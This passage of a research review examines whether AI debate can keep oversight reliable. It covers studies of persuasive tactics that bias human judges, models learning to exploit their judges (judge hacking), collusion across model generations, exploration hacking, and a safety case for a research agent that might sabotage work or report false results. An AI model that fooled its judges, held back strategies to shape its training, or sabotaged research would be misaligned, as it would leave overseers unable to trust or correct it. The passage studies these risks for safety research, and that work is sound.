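Even when the facts are fixed, a debater can influence how the judge interprets them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. Both debaters had the same evidence and were not allowed to invent any. The researchers rewrote the correct side's speeches in some debates and the wrong side's in others, adding length, jargon, logical fallacies, or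 an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion.

Across 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the shift applied evenly, a judge who was normally right 70% of the time would be right about 61% of the time when only the wrong side used these tactics. No tactic had a significant effect alone, so the study cannot show which ones mattered. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it. The result therefore shows that some tactics already selected to work on models also work on people. Liu and colleagues did not train the debaters to exploit their human judges, as a capable adversary might.

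Experimenters also need questions with known answers, which usually means that a person with enough time, or a program, can settle them. This selects for questions that have a convincing argument for the true answer. Debate is supposed to help with questions that no one can settle, some of which may have no such argument. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that a project will fail even though no short chain of reasoning can prove it. On such questions, nobody could measure whether judge accuracy was still rising.

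In the mathematics experiment, the judge and the debaters were Gemini models with similar architectures and training data. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a superhuman system might face different kinds of failures. Similar training might help a judge follow the debaters' reasoning, but it might also give the judge the same blind spots.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix this. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

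A superhuman debater might also use strategies that no judge has encountered. Current models are already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations, according to a series of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy by text message. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters.

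The researchers then used the AI to coach 43 of the debaters it had beaten, but it was still 4.1 points ahead. The difference disappeared when they limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, so its advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information faster.

These conversations had no opposing debater and no correct answer, so they provide no direct evidence about judge accuracy. They show that at least one source of superhuman persuasion is easy to identify and restrict. Kenton and colleagues' word limit on the critic was a similar restriction, but without the correct answers, they could not have seen that they needed it. If debaters used an unfamiliar strategy and developers had no answer key, the developers might not know what to restrict. For example, a word limit would not prevent an obfuscated argument.

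### Whether each generation can judge the next

Developers might never need a model to judge debaters far more capable than itself. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to serve as judges in training their successors, so each judge would be only one generation behind the debaters. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of judging answers themselves. If this works, judges only have to be accurate across the small capability gaps that experiments already cover.

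However, a small capability gap doesn't prevent judge hacking. The model in Kenton and colleagues' baseline began slightly below its judge's level and still learned to exploit the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using a fixed judge's approval as the reward and no critic. One judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it was judging, yet the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 16% to 47%.

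Wang also tested whether a judge's own skill at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training, better explains how badly the judge does. Across 12 pairings, judges that were more skilled at the start accepted fewer additional wrong answers by the end (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner.

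This suggests that developers should worry about how good the judge is at the task, as well as how close it is to the model it supervises. But Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case scalable oversight is meant for. The models were also very small, and Wang did not test whether a critic would have changed the pattern.

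The two closest tests of debate with neighboring model generations gave different results. Claude Opus 4.5 judged its successor's puzzle solutions much more accurately with a critic. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 became no more accurate after judging debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, but its final accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. The judge had much more to learn in the puzzle test.

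Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If oversight has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each generation, it succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because a model that one judge wrongly approves becomes the next judge. Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, then training them so that they gain nothing by colluding. If the chain starts well, each generation may be easier to oversee than the gap between the first and last models would suggest. But one failure can undermine oversight of every later generation, and experiments on a single generation can't measure that risk.

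### What a safety case would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each project. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest.

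The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm.

Experiments to date offer some support for the first claim. Kenton and colleagues found that their proposer and critic each eventually stopped improving against the other. But a model could also stop improving because it avoids trying winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They suggest testing for it by continuing to train the critic while holding the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer probably was not avoiding better strategies. They do not yet know how to reliably guarantee that a model is not exploration hacking.

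The shape of the accuracy curve also matters for this claim. The safety case applies to debaters about as persuasive as training can make them, but the experiments mostly measure the start of the curve. A rise in accuracy over the first 200 rating points would not show that debaters are honest at the end of the curve.

The second claim requires that the debate reach the same verdict as an imaginary process in which the judge reviews every possible argument and reply. The verdicts could differ if a debater uses obfuscated arguments, or if tiny changes in probability reverse the answer. The imaginary process could itself be wrong. For example, a debater might use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss the switch. Human judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect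 this to be one of the hardest parts to establish, and Liu and colleagues measured an error of this kind, a shift of 8.6 points.

For the third claim, the developers would continue debate training during deployment. The fourth depends on arithmetic. Suppose that sabotage takes at least 10 bad actions and that the agent performs 200 actions in each project before a reset. If 1% of its actions are bad, independently of one another, it takes 10 or more bad actions in fewer than one in 10,000 projects. At 5%, it does so in more than half of them. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as the worst possible one. By that standard, the model in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment would be far too unreliable, since even at its best it was wrong on about a quarter of the problems. Most of its mistakes were probably honest. However, an agent planning sabotage could concentrate its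 bad actions in one project, and the independence assumption would then be too generous.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from established practice in safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life, and alignment research has paid too little attention to that purpose.

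Even if completed, the sketch would cover only a slightly superhuman system whose individual mistakes do limited damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is not "*extremely* superhuman", partly because a much more capable one might manipulate its own training. They expect the assumption of limited damage to fail for the most dangerous systems, and have only early ideas for extending the argument to them.
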